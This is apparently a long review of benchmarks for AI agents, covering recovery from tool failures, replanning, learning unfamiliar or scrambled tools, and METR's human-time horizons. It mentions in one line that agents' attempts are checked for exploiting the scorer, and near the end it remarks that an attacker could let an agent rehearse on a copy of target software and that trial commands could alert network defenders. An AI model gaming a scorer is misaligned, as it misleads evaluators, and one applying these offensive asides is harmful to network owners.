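Zhu and colleagues report that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised success without faults by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that larger models don't acquire automatically.

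The figure comes from straight lines fitted to only six open-weight models from four developers, which differ in training data and methods as well as size. A better test is to compare models of the same generation from one developer. Qwen3.5-397B has about 11 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, so the fitted lines predict a gain of about 19 points in success without faults and 5 points in recovery. In the runs without the warning, success without faults rose only from 41.5% to 42%, and the average recovery rate stayed at about 30%. In the other set of runs, the gains were 6.5 and 3.2 points, a ratio of about 2.

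Parameter count is also a rough measure of size for these models. Qwen3.5-397B uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. Qwen3.6-27B did just as well as Qwen3.5-397B on fault-free tasks.

A ratio of percentage points can also mislead, because most of the six models almost never recover from implicit failures. A model can get much better at an early stage, such as noticing the failure, before its final score rises much.

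The main results better support the broader claim that recovery differs from general skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate without faults, but its average across the four failure types without the warning was 22%, behind GLM-5.1 (27%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (26%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (31%) and GPT-5.5 (31%).

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the tasks and also took the top two places overall. They had no visible advantage on the tasks themselves, since both scored below Claude and GLM-5.1 when nothing failed. But if either model also wrote the false replies, it could have an advantage on the implicit failures, because a model may more easily recognise the kinds of error it tends to invent.

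### Switching to a substitute tool

In the broken-tool setting of the Agent Planning Benchmark, Sun and colleagues test a single decision. The model reads a partly finished task in which an important tool has just returned an error. Its list of tools now includes a substitute that does the same job under a completely different name, sometimes with different parameter names. The model writes only its next action, and the evaluators sort it into one of five types:

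| Model | Uses the substitute | Uses some other tool | Retries the broken tool | Refuses | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

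The table shows the share of each behaviour, so not everything outside the first column is a failure. Sun and colleagues treat the substitute as the best choice, but an agent that used another tool may have found a different way to continue. A retry can also be sensible after one error. Gemini 3 Pro almost never retried, which counts in its favour here but would hurt it on ToolMaze's level 1 temporary failures, where a retry is the only way to finish the task.

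Qwen3-VL-235B chose the substitute as often as the best proprietary models, although its complete plans were far worse. Finding a tool with a matching description is evidently much easier than planning a whole task. The models also had a clear error to react to and a suitable replacement in view, so their scores of nearly 80% don't contradict the much lower scores on ToolMaze.

Because the test ends after one action, it can't detect an agent that switches tools and later drifts back to the broken one. On *Loud/Quiet*, a benchmark that Woo and colleagues summarise, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) addresses this by switching the reliable group of tools more than once during a session. An agent has adapted if it moves to the new group rather than persevering with the old one out of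 habit.

### How the error reaches the model

A harness normally passes a tool's error to the model as another message in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested whether the way the harness passes on the error affects the model's response. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and fixed their study plans before collecting data. They grouped errors by whether the model should repeat the call, call again with a corrected value, or stop and tell the user.

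The default works badly for many models. When an ordinary tool message reported a temporary error, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

Woo and colleagues then compared this default with four other ways of delivering the same error:

| Failed call and its result | What the harness adds | Where it adds it |
|---|---|---|
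| Kept | One sentence of guidance | At the end of the tool's message |
| Removed | A note describing the failure, with the same guidance | Usually at the end of the user's earlier message |
| Kept | The same note and guidance | In a new user message after the failure |
| Removed | The same note and guidance | In a new user message |

For a temporary error, the guidance states that a retry should succeed. Since it names the right action, a high score shows that the model follows advice, not that it could have diagnosed the error alone. The last three versions contain identical text, though, so any difference between them must come from where the note is placed or whether the failed call is removed. Random variation doesn't affect these comparisons because the software always gives the same output for the same input. The results may differ under the random sampling that agents normally use.

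Removing the failed call made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should. Keeping the call and adding a new user message avoided this problem. Across all the models, this worked about as well as removing the call, but it wasn't the best for every model.

Woo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long calculations. But the models repeated the call even more often when the failed attempt was deleted from their history.

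Woo and colleagues also built their method into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, and tested it on ToolMaze. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software infers the type of fault from the wording of the error, and the models did better still when a harness received the exact type instead. On *Loud/Quiet*, which includes silent corruption, the method produced no measurable gain, but they used only 24 tasks.

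Another approach is to use software to detect failures for the model. In a study summarised by Woo and colleagues, monitoring programs checked each tool's result and attached a message that named the problem and the tools available for recovery. Average success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, which fits the view that noticing and locating faults are major weaknesses. But the models still failed about 72% of tasks on average, which means much of the difficulty has other causes.

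Woo and colleagues tested 13 models, none of which is among the strongest proprietary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on ToolMaze when the prompt included a warning, which suggests that stronger models are sensitive to such changes too, although the warning changed the advice and not how the error was delivered.

### When the way around is longer

The substitute in the broken-tool setting takes one step, but the workaround can be much longer in *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Valmeekam and colleagues' PlanBench. *PlanBench-XL* has 327 retail tasks and a collection of 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the whole collection. On each turn it searches for tools, calls one it has found, or gives its final answer, with a limit of 100 turns. The shortest solutions use five to nine different tools, and a task takes about 25 turns on average.

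An agent might have an order number and need to find out whether the customer's refund has arrived. It can search forwards, for tools that accept an order number, or backwards, for tools that return a refund status. Usually no single tool connects the two, so the agent has to work out which intermediate facts it needs.

In the block mode, some tools on the useful routes stop working, and the agent isn't told which. When it searches for one of them, it receives a replacement that returns an error, returns nonsense (such as a refund status of "tuna"), or does a related but different job (such as giving the status of the order instead of the refund). All models face the same blocks, and at least one working route always remains.

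GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly when nothing was blocked. Its accuracy fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.36% when that route was the longest.

The extra length of the new route probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 51.9% to 11.36%. A longer route gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, but by the compounding formula, the remaining route would have to be about 3.3 times as long as the usual one to cause a fall this large, since 0.519^3.3 is about 0.11. The agent also has to find the new route, recognise the faulty tools and avoid using up its turns on dead ends. Liu and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble when the failure produced no error message, which agrees with the ToolMaze results.

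Every task includes tool search, so the accuracy figures don't distinguish an agent that kept trying a blocked route too long from one that never found the alternative. They do show that success in choosing a ready-made substitute is a poor predictor of how well an agent recovers when it has to assemble the alternative itself. An intruder on a computer network faces this harder task when defenders close a route.

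### When the situation changes

A plan can also fail because conditions change, even when every tool works. For example, an agent might find the cheapest flight, but the price rises before it books. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks built around such changes. Some changes depend on time, such as seats selling out, and some on place, such as an address outside a delivery zone. Others depend on both, such as rush-hour traffic that spreads from one district to another.

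Each task has a hidden trigger. When its condition is met, the software changes the state of the simulated world or the available tools. To ensure the change matters, Hui and colleagues had one agent write a plan that ignored it and another carry out that plan. They kept the task only if the plan failed, so an agent can't pass by sticking to its original plan.

The solvable tasks have three levels of difficulty, and code checks the final state. In the remaining tasks, the change makes the goal impossible. The agent must recognise this and tell the simulated user, and a language model judges whether it did.

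Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.39% averaged over three runs. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 32.16%, but with 227 tasks, that difference is too small to rank the two reliably. GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.92% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.14%. All the models did worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

Hui and colleagues found three recurring mistakes in the failed attempts, which closely match the stages of replanning. Some agents didn't notice a change and kept acting on information that was no longer true. Others noticed a problem but misjudged its cause. Still others revised the plan sensibly but didn't check that the revision had worked. Agents in business tasks often made this last mistake too.

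Hui and colleagues used these mistakes to improve training data. They took records of agents at work and reordered, deleted or changed tool calls to remove the faulty patterns. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,212 of the corrected records, followed by reinforcement learning. It scored 27.17%, about the same as the far larger GLM-5.1 and more than twice Qwen3.5-35B's 12.48%.

The result suggests that training can improve replanning without making models larger, but it doesn't yet show that the improvement carries over to other settings. The training tasks were built the same way as the test, so the small model may have learned what kinds of surprise to expect from STT-Arena.

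## Using tools the model has not seen before

When a tool broke and its replacement had a clear description, the strongest models chose the replacement almost 80% of the time. A real replacement may have a poor description or none. The traveller's new hotel service needs another call to confirm a booking. An agent can learn this by reading the documentation, studying an example booking, or calling the service and checking the response.

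### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

| Kind | Example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Released after training | A hotel service that opened last month | The model remembers nothing about it |
| Changed since training | The old service now takes nights instead of a departure date | The model remembers the old version and may use it without checking |
| Missing or misleading documentation | The description doesn't mention that a booking needs confirming | An agent that follows the description leaves the traveller without a room |
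| Meaningless name and description | A tool called "fn_7a2" with an input called "arg_0" | The model can't guess what the tool does before calling it |

A single tool can be unfamiliar in more than one of these ways. A new service often has thin documentation, for instance.

### Checking that a tool is new to a model

The simplest way to check whether a tool is new to a model is to compare the tool's release date with the end of the model's training data. This check can be wrong, because the model may never have learned an old function that was rare in its training text, and it may be able to guess how a new function works if the function closely follows the usual conventions.

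Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *PlanBench-XL*, built *NovelAPIBench* from functions in Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that programmers install. They used both a date and a test of the model to select unfamiliar functions. For each of 21 libraries, they compared the last release before December 2023 with the latest one and chose as candidates the functions that were new or had changed parameters. A language model then wrote 2,330 programming tasks around these functions, each with a gap in the code for the tested model to fill.

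Each model attempted every task three times without any information about the function. If any attempt succeeded, Liu and colleagues dropped the task for that model. They also dropped tasks that GPT-5-mini couldn't solve in three attempts with full information, since these might be faulty or too hard.

A model can fail a task three times even if it has seen the function before. A task that the model solves with probability p stays in the set with probability (1 − p)^3, which is 51% when p is 20%. Few such tasks seem to have stayed in, since the main model solved only 0.3% of 348 tasks in a later run without information.

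Unfamiliarity is not the only possible cause of these failures. The solution has to call the target function, but the task description never names it. A monitor records each call to the function and, in most tasks, compares the function's return values or inputs with those in the reference solution. A model that does the same job with its own code therefore fails. Without information, the main model failed 83.1% of tasks by choosing another function or avoiding the target one. In some of these cases, it may have had no reason to look for that function.

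The monitor is still necessary, because without it a model could pass by avoiding the new function. But the monitor doesn't compare the program's final output with the correct one, so a pass shows that the model used the function properly, not that the whole program works.

This kind of benchmark becomes outdated quickly. A function from 2024 was new to models trained before then, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on thousands of programs that use it, in which case the same task measures memory. Liu and colleagues therefore designed the process so that evaluators can repeat it with a later date, newer libraries and another model. The drawback is that each model gets its own set of tasks, so to compare their six models fairly, they used the 1,405 tasks common to all six sets.

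### Which information helps most

The six models are small coding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, not frontier models. Their scores don't show how well the strongest systems use new functions, but the experiment does separate the kinds of information that a model might need. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,670 tasks:

| Information in the prompt | What it would be for the hotel service | Tasks solved |
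|---|---|---|
| Examples of use | Code that books a room for two nights | 67.2% |
| Source code | The program behind the booking function | 50.0% |
| Signature | The function's name and its parameters | 43.0% |
| Description of behaviour | An explanation of how bookings and holds work | 3.2% |
| Signature and examples | | 69.5% |
| All four | | 71.4% |

An example shows which function to call, what inputs to give it and how to fit the call into a program. The low score for descriptions, 3.2%, is weak evidence against written explanations in general. Judging by the example that Liu and colleagues publish, a description explains how a function works without naming it, and a model can hardly call a function whose name it doesn't know.

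The results may also overstate how much examples help, because the language model that wrote the tasks could see the examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with new ones, scores fell, but examples were still the most useful kind of information.

In all six models, adding a function's signature to the examples helped more when the function had changed than when it was new. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. An example shows one correct call but may not reveal which part differs from the version the model learned.

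In these tests, the prompt contained information about only the right function. In practice, an agent usually has to search for this information. Liu and colleagues simulated this with a search program that picked the five best-matching passages from a collection covering every candidate function in the same field. With all four kinds of information in the collection, the success rate fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

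Part of the loss remained even when the search worked. On the 960 tasks where the search found the right function in all four conditions compared, success with full information fell by 6.4 points. The implied loss on the other 710 tasks is about 39 points, so most of the loss came from tasks where the search was less reliable. The 6.4-point loss may come from incomplete passages or distracting ones about other functions. Irrelevant tools also made GPT-5's plans worse in Sun and colleagues' tests.

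Fine-tuning the 7B model, which means training it further on chosen examples, made it better at using information about functions it had never practised. The examples covered other functions. With full information, success on 348 held-out tasks rose from 71.3% to 82.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 85.3% with RAFT, a method designed for use with retrieved documents. Without the information, neither fine-tuned version solved more than 2.3% of the tasks, so training had not taught the model what the new functions do.

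### From reading to trying

Early work on new tools relied on large training sets or good documentation. ToolLLM (2023) was a model fine-tuned on records of tool use from more than 16,000 real-world services. Hsieh and colleagues argued in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023) that a model could use a tool by reading its documentation, without demonstrations. Neither approach helps much when a tool is unlike those in the training set and its documentation is wrong.

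Another approach is to train models to try a tool before relying on it. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One learned only from records of correct solutions, while the other, ToolMaster, learned from records in which a stronger model first made test calls and later corrected its own mistakes.

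They then compared familiar and unfamiliar tools on ToolHop, a benchmark in which each question requires several tools in succession. They divided the tools into low, medium and high similarity groups of roughly equal size, based on how closely each tool's documentation resembled that of the tools in the training data.

On 330 questions that required tools from all three groups, the version trained on correct solutions called high-similarity tools more often than tools from the other groups, while ToolMaster called the three groups about equally often. ToolMaster also had a larger advantage on questions with at least one low-similarity tool than on questions with only high-similarity tools.

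This fits the idea that test calls help most with unfamiliar tools, but the comparison has weaknesses. Questions that need more tools are more likely to include an unfamiliar one, so questions with unfamiliar tools may also be longer. When Gao and colleagues looked at individual tools, ToolMaster's largest gains were in both the low- and high-similarity groups, so the benefit did not simply grow as tools became less familiar. The similarity score covers only the fine-tuning data, and Qwen's original training data may have included text about a "low-similarity" tool.

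### Learning badly documented tools

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a tool may be hard to understand. Sometimes nobody has written down what it does, although somebody could. Other tools are too complex to describe fully. For example, even the makers of a search engine can't predict how it will rank the results of every query.

Hallinan and colleagues' method, ToolObserver, has an agent write its own documentation. The agent attempts a task, then an editor model reads the record of the attempt and rewrites the tools' descriptions. The agent tries again with the new descriptions, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested the method with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in three settings.

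Each of 150 tasks comes with two to four simple functions for jobs such as looking up the weather. When the functions had descriptions but no list of parameters, the models scored 0% at first because they kept calling the functions without any input. ToolObserver raised success to 86%, compared with 95% when the models had complete documentation.

In the hardest version, the functions had meaningless names and no descriptions. GPT-5 still reached 80% with ToolObserver, compared with 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately before the task begins. The 80% came after an average of 3.4 rounds of practice and rewriting on the same task, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would do on a first attempt.

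**Chess programs.** The agent doesn't choose its own moves. On each turn, it picks one of several chess programs and plays the move that program suggests. In one version, four programs each specialise in a different phase of the game, and in the other, three programs differ in playing strength. The table shows how often GPT-5 picked the best program:

| Programs | Random choice | No documentation | ToolObserver | Accurate documentation |
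|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four phase specialists | 25% | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Three playing strengths | 33% | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |

When GPT-5 used ToolObserver's descriptions to choose among programs of three playing strengths, it picked the strongest less often than random choice would. Hallinan and colleagues argue that the second-strongest program is often good enough to win, and GPT-5's playing rating did rise from 1,572 to 1,756. With accurate documentation, its rating was 2,341.

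In one test, models use nine search tools, each covering a different subject, to answer questions that require hard-to-find facts. ToolObserver raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it scored with accurate tool descriptions. When a general search tool was also available, ToolObserver raised accuracy only from 21.8% to 22.1%, while accurate descriptions gave 27.8%. This second gain is about two more correct answers on the 747 questions, though Hallinan and colleagues describe it as recovering a significant part of the gap.

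The agents learned fastest when a mistake produced a clear error. If a function needs a city and the agent doesn't supply one, the error shows what is missing. But a weak chess program still returns a legal move, and a search tool aimed at the wrong subject still returns real documents, so neither produces an error. These cases resemble implicit failures, which models also had trouble noticing on ToolMaze.

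### When names reveal nothing

Giving tools random names prevents a model from recognizing them by name from its training. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 simulated tools for jobs such as listing files or testing a network connection. It replaced the names of the tools, their inputs and the fields in their replies with arbitrary labels, much as obfuscated planning problems do. The words for success and failure were also arbitrary.

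An agent that calls a tool with the wrong inputs gets an error that lists the correct labels and data types but doesn't explain what they mean. The agent has to work that out from the tool's replies. Each episode has five tasks, so the agent can use what it learns in one task to finish the next. It has 100 actions per task.

Toh and colleagues then added three complications, first separately and then together:

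- **Swapped names.** Between tasks, a quarter of the names move to different tools.
- **Random failures.** Each valid call has a 15% chance of timing out.
- **Short windows.** In some tasks, the agent has only 10 actions to finish after a certain call.

The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent completed all five tasks:

| Model | Normal names | Scrambled | Scrambled and swapped | Scrambled, random failures | Scrambled, short windows | All complications |
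|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% | 65% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 35% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95% | 55% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Average of 15 models | 93% | 32% | 23% | 26% | 19% | 3% |

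Each model had 20 episodes per condition, so one episode is worth 5 percentage points.

Toh and colleagues emphasise the fall in the average from 93% to 3%. Most of that fall comes from scrambling the names alone, which caused many of the smaller models to fail. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Gemini models in the table did not fall when the names were scrambled, so these models can identify a tool from its behaviour. They had to do more work, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, needed about 81 actions per episode instead of 25.

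An episode fails if any one of its five tasks fails, so the zeros in the last column also leave out partial success. With all the complications, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 4.05.

GPT-5.4 scored low partly because it stopped too early. In every failed episode with scrambled names, it ended the session while it still had actions left. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same when Toh and colleagues set it to low reasoning effort, and its score with scrambled names fell from 100% to 55%. Telling GPT-5.4 to keep trying might therefore raise its score, as the warning about tool failures raised scores on ToolMaze.

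### Noticing a pattern in the changes

An agent could exploit the pattern in the swapped names. Suppose q1 was the flight search, q2 the hotel search and q3 the messaging tool. After a swap, the agent calls q1 for flights and gets a reply from the messaging tool. The messaging tool used to be q3, so the agent tries q3 and reaches the hotel search. The hotel search used to be q2, so it tries q2 and finds the flight search.

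Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing. Each swap in the benchmark moves 7 of the 28 names in a single ring, so tracing takes at most six extra calls if the agent's notes are complete. A task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4) ≈ 71%.

Multiplying by six gives about 4.25 expected extra calls per task. From the second task onwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 actions beyond the five needed for a direct solution, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9. Toh and colleagues conclude that the models search exhaustively instead of working out where a tool has gone.

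The comparison overstates how many extra actions the swaps caused, because the models also needed extra actions when no names were swapped. Subtracting those leaves about 19 actions for Gemini and 21 for Claude, which is between four and five times as many as tracing requires. Tracing also works reliably only if the agent has identified all 28 tools during the first task. By the end of that task, the two models had received responses from an average of about 21 and 22 tools.

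The models' behavior after they found a moved tool is more direct evidence. Gemini tried the next name in the ring within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a random choice. Claude did so 14.1% of the time, slightly better than the 10.6% expected by chance. More reasoning reduced Claude's wasted searching but did not make it follow the ring more often.

Notes helped more with remembering than with inference. When Toh and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a lasting record of what it had learned, its score with all the complications rose from 20% to 50%, but it still didn't follow the ring reliably. This may not matter much to an operator who can allow many calls, because exhaustive search usually works eventually.

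### Unfamiliar settings and long chains

A direct solution in *ScrambleToolBench* takes about five actions per task. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer tasks, designed as escape rooms. The agent receives tools, objects and clues, and feeds the output of one tool into another until it obtains the code that opens the exit. Some tools and objects stay hidden until the agent solves an earlier step.

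There are 270 tasks, with 5 to 25 tools and objects linked in each. The last column below applies the compounding formula, raising the score for 5 linked items to the fifth power to predict the score for 25:

| | 5 items | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Predicted for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 59% |
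| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 65% |

Guo and colleagues see the growing gap between people and models as a sign that models generalise poorly to unfamiliar settings. Claude's decline doesn't require that explanation, because a constant chance of error per item predicts it almost exactly. Gemini's fall to 13.3% on tasks with 25 items is far too large for a constant chance of error to explain, even allowing for the small sample of 30 tasks.

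Most failures involved losing track of a long chain. With 20 items, Claude called tools before it had the necessary inputs in 17% of the relevant cases. Only 48% of its calls to later tools used values from the right earlier step, compared with 53% for Gemini. With 5 items, most models scored 77% to 90%.

This makes the benchmark a better test of long chains than of unfamiliar tools. Most of its 32 basic tools do standard jobs such as encoding text, calculating a checksum or finding the shortest path through a network. After a failed call, the environment also identifies the incorrect inputs, which an undocumented tool often wouldn't do.

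### What the tests leave out

The evidence on strong models is better for disguised tools than for new ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to discover that an arbitrary label meant "list the files", but they already knew the usual system tools, which gave them good guesses to test. A tool that does something the model has never encountered would be harder to identify, and neither *ScrambleToolBench* nor *AgentEscapeBench* focuses on such tools. *NovelAPIBench* comes closer, but it tested small models. None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

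Trying out a tool was also safer in the tests than it often is in practice. The scrambled tools in *ScrambleToolBench* only return information, so an agent can call all 28 without damaging anything. Gao and colleagues warn that a model trained to explore could do harm if a test call changes data. A trial booking with the hotel service might cost the traveller money, and a trial command on someone else's network might alert its defenders. An attacker who can get a copy of the same software could let an agent practise on it first, as GPT-5 did with the undocumented functions. The attacker would then depend much less on the agent's first attempt.

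## Measuring task length in human working time

The tests described so far measure task length in moves, clicks or tool calls, which makes their scores hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do without help, instead measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR announced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it argued that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

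A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon refers to the person's working time, not the agent's. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### From human times to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (√(1 × 4)). If there is no usable time, METR generally relies on an expert's estimate.

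The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR's reviewers also look for attempts that exploited the scorer or ran short of tokens.

Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes people a time t,

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where σ is the function used in item response theory to turn any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for the task length at which the model succeeds with probability p gives

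t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, it is about 71 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve to each sample.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to measure 14 models again. These are five of the results:

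| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that affects all of these values. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's 50% horizon, so a curve that is too flat reaches 50% at too long a task length. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

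Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It also noted on the series' web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January data, the doubling time is also about seven months over the whole period, but it is 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with less than fourfold at seven months.

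The choice of tasks affects these rates. With the original suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises another doubt about the speed-up. Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, using the same 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

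This may explain part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, but not the growth after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch in February 2025, and Opus 4.6's horizon a year later was about 12 times as long, a doubling roughly every 100 days.

The trend also seems to withstand errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the trend as well as the horizons.

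METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

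### Why the suite reached its ceiling

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, evaluators need to test it on enough tasks it often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has few such tasks for the strongest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for just five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest.

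Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can move a horizon by hours. When METR left out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

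The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than they appear, because overestimating a task's time can place it among the longest.

METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more random error to the times, watching how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no error. The extrapolation lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. This estimate is very rough, since the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

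### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. It has no separate slope, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. Setting P to 0.8 gives

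t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The gap is similar in the later data for Opus 4.6, where Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours and METR's fitted curve gives about 70 minutes.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, which was then 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk of failure in every task, six attempts at one of these tasks would all end the same way only about 3% to 7% of the time.

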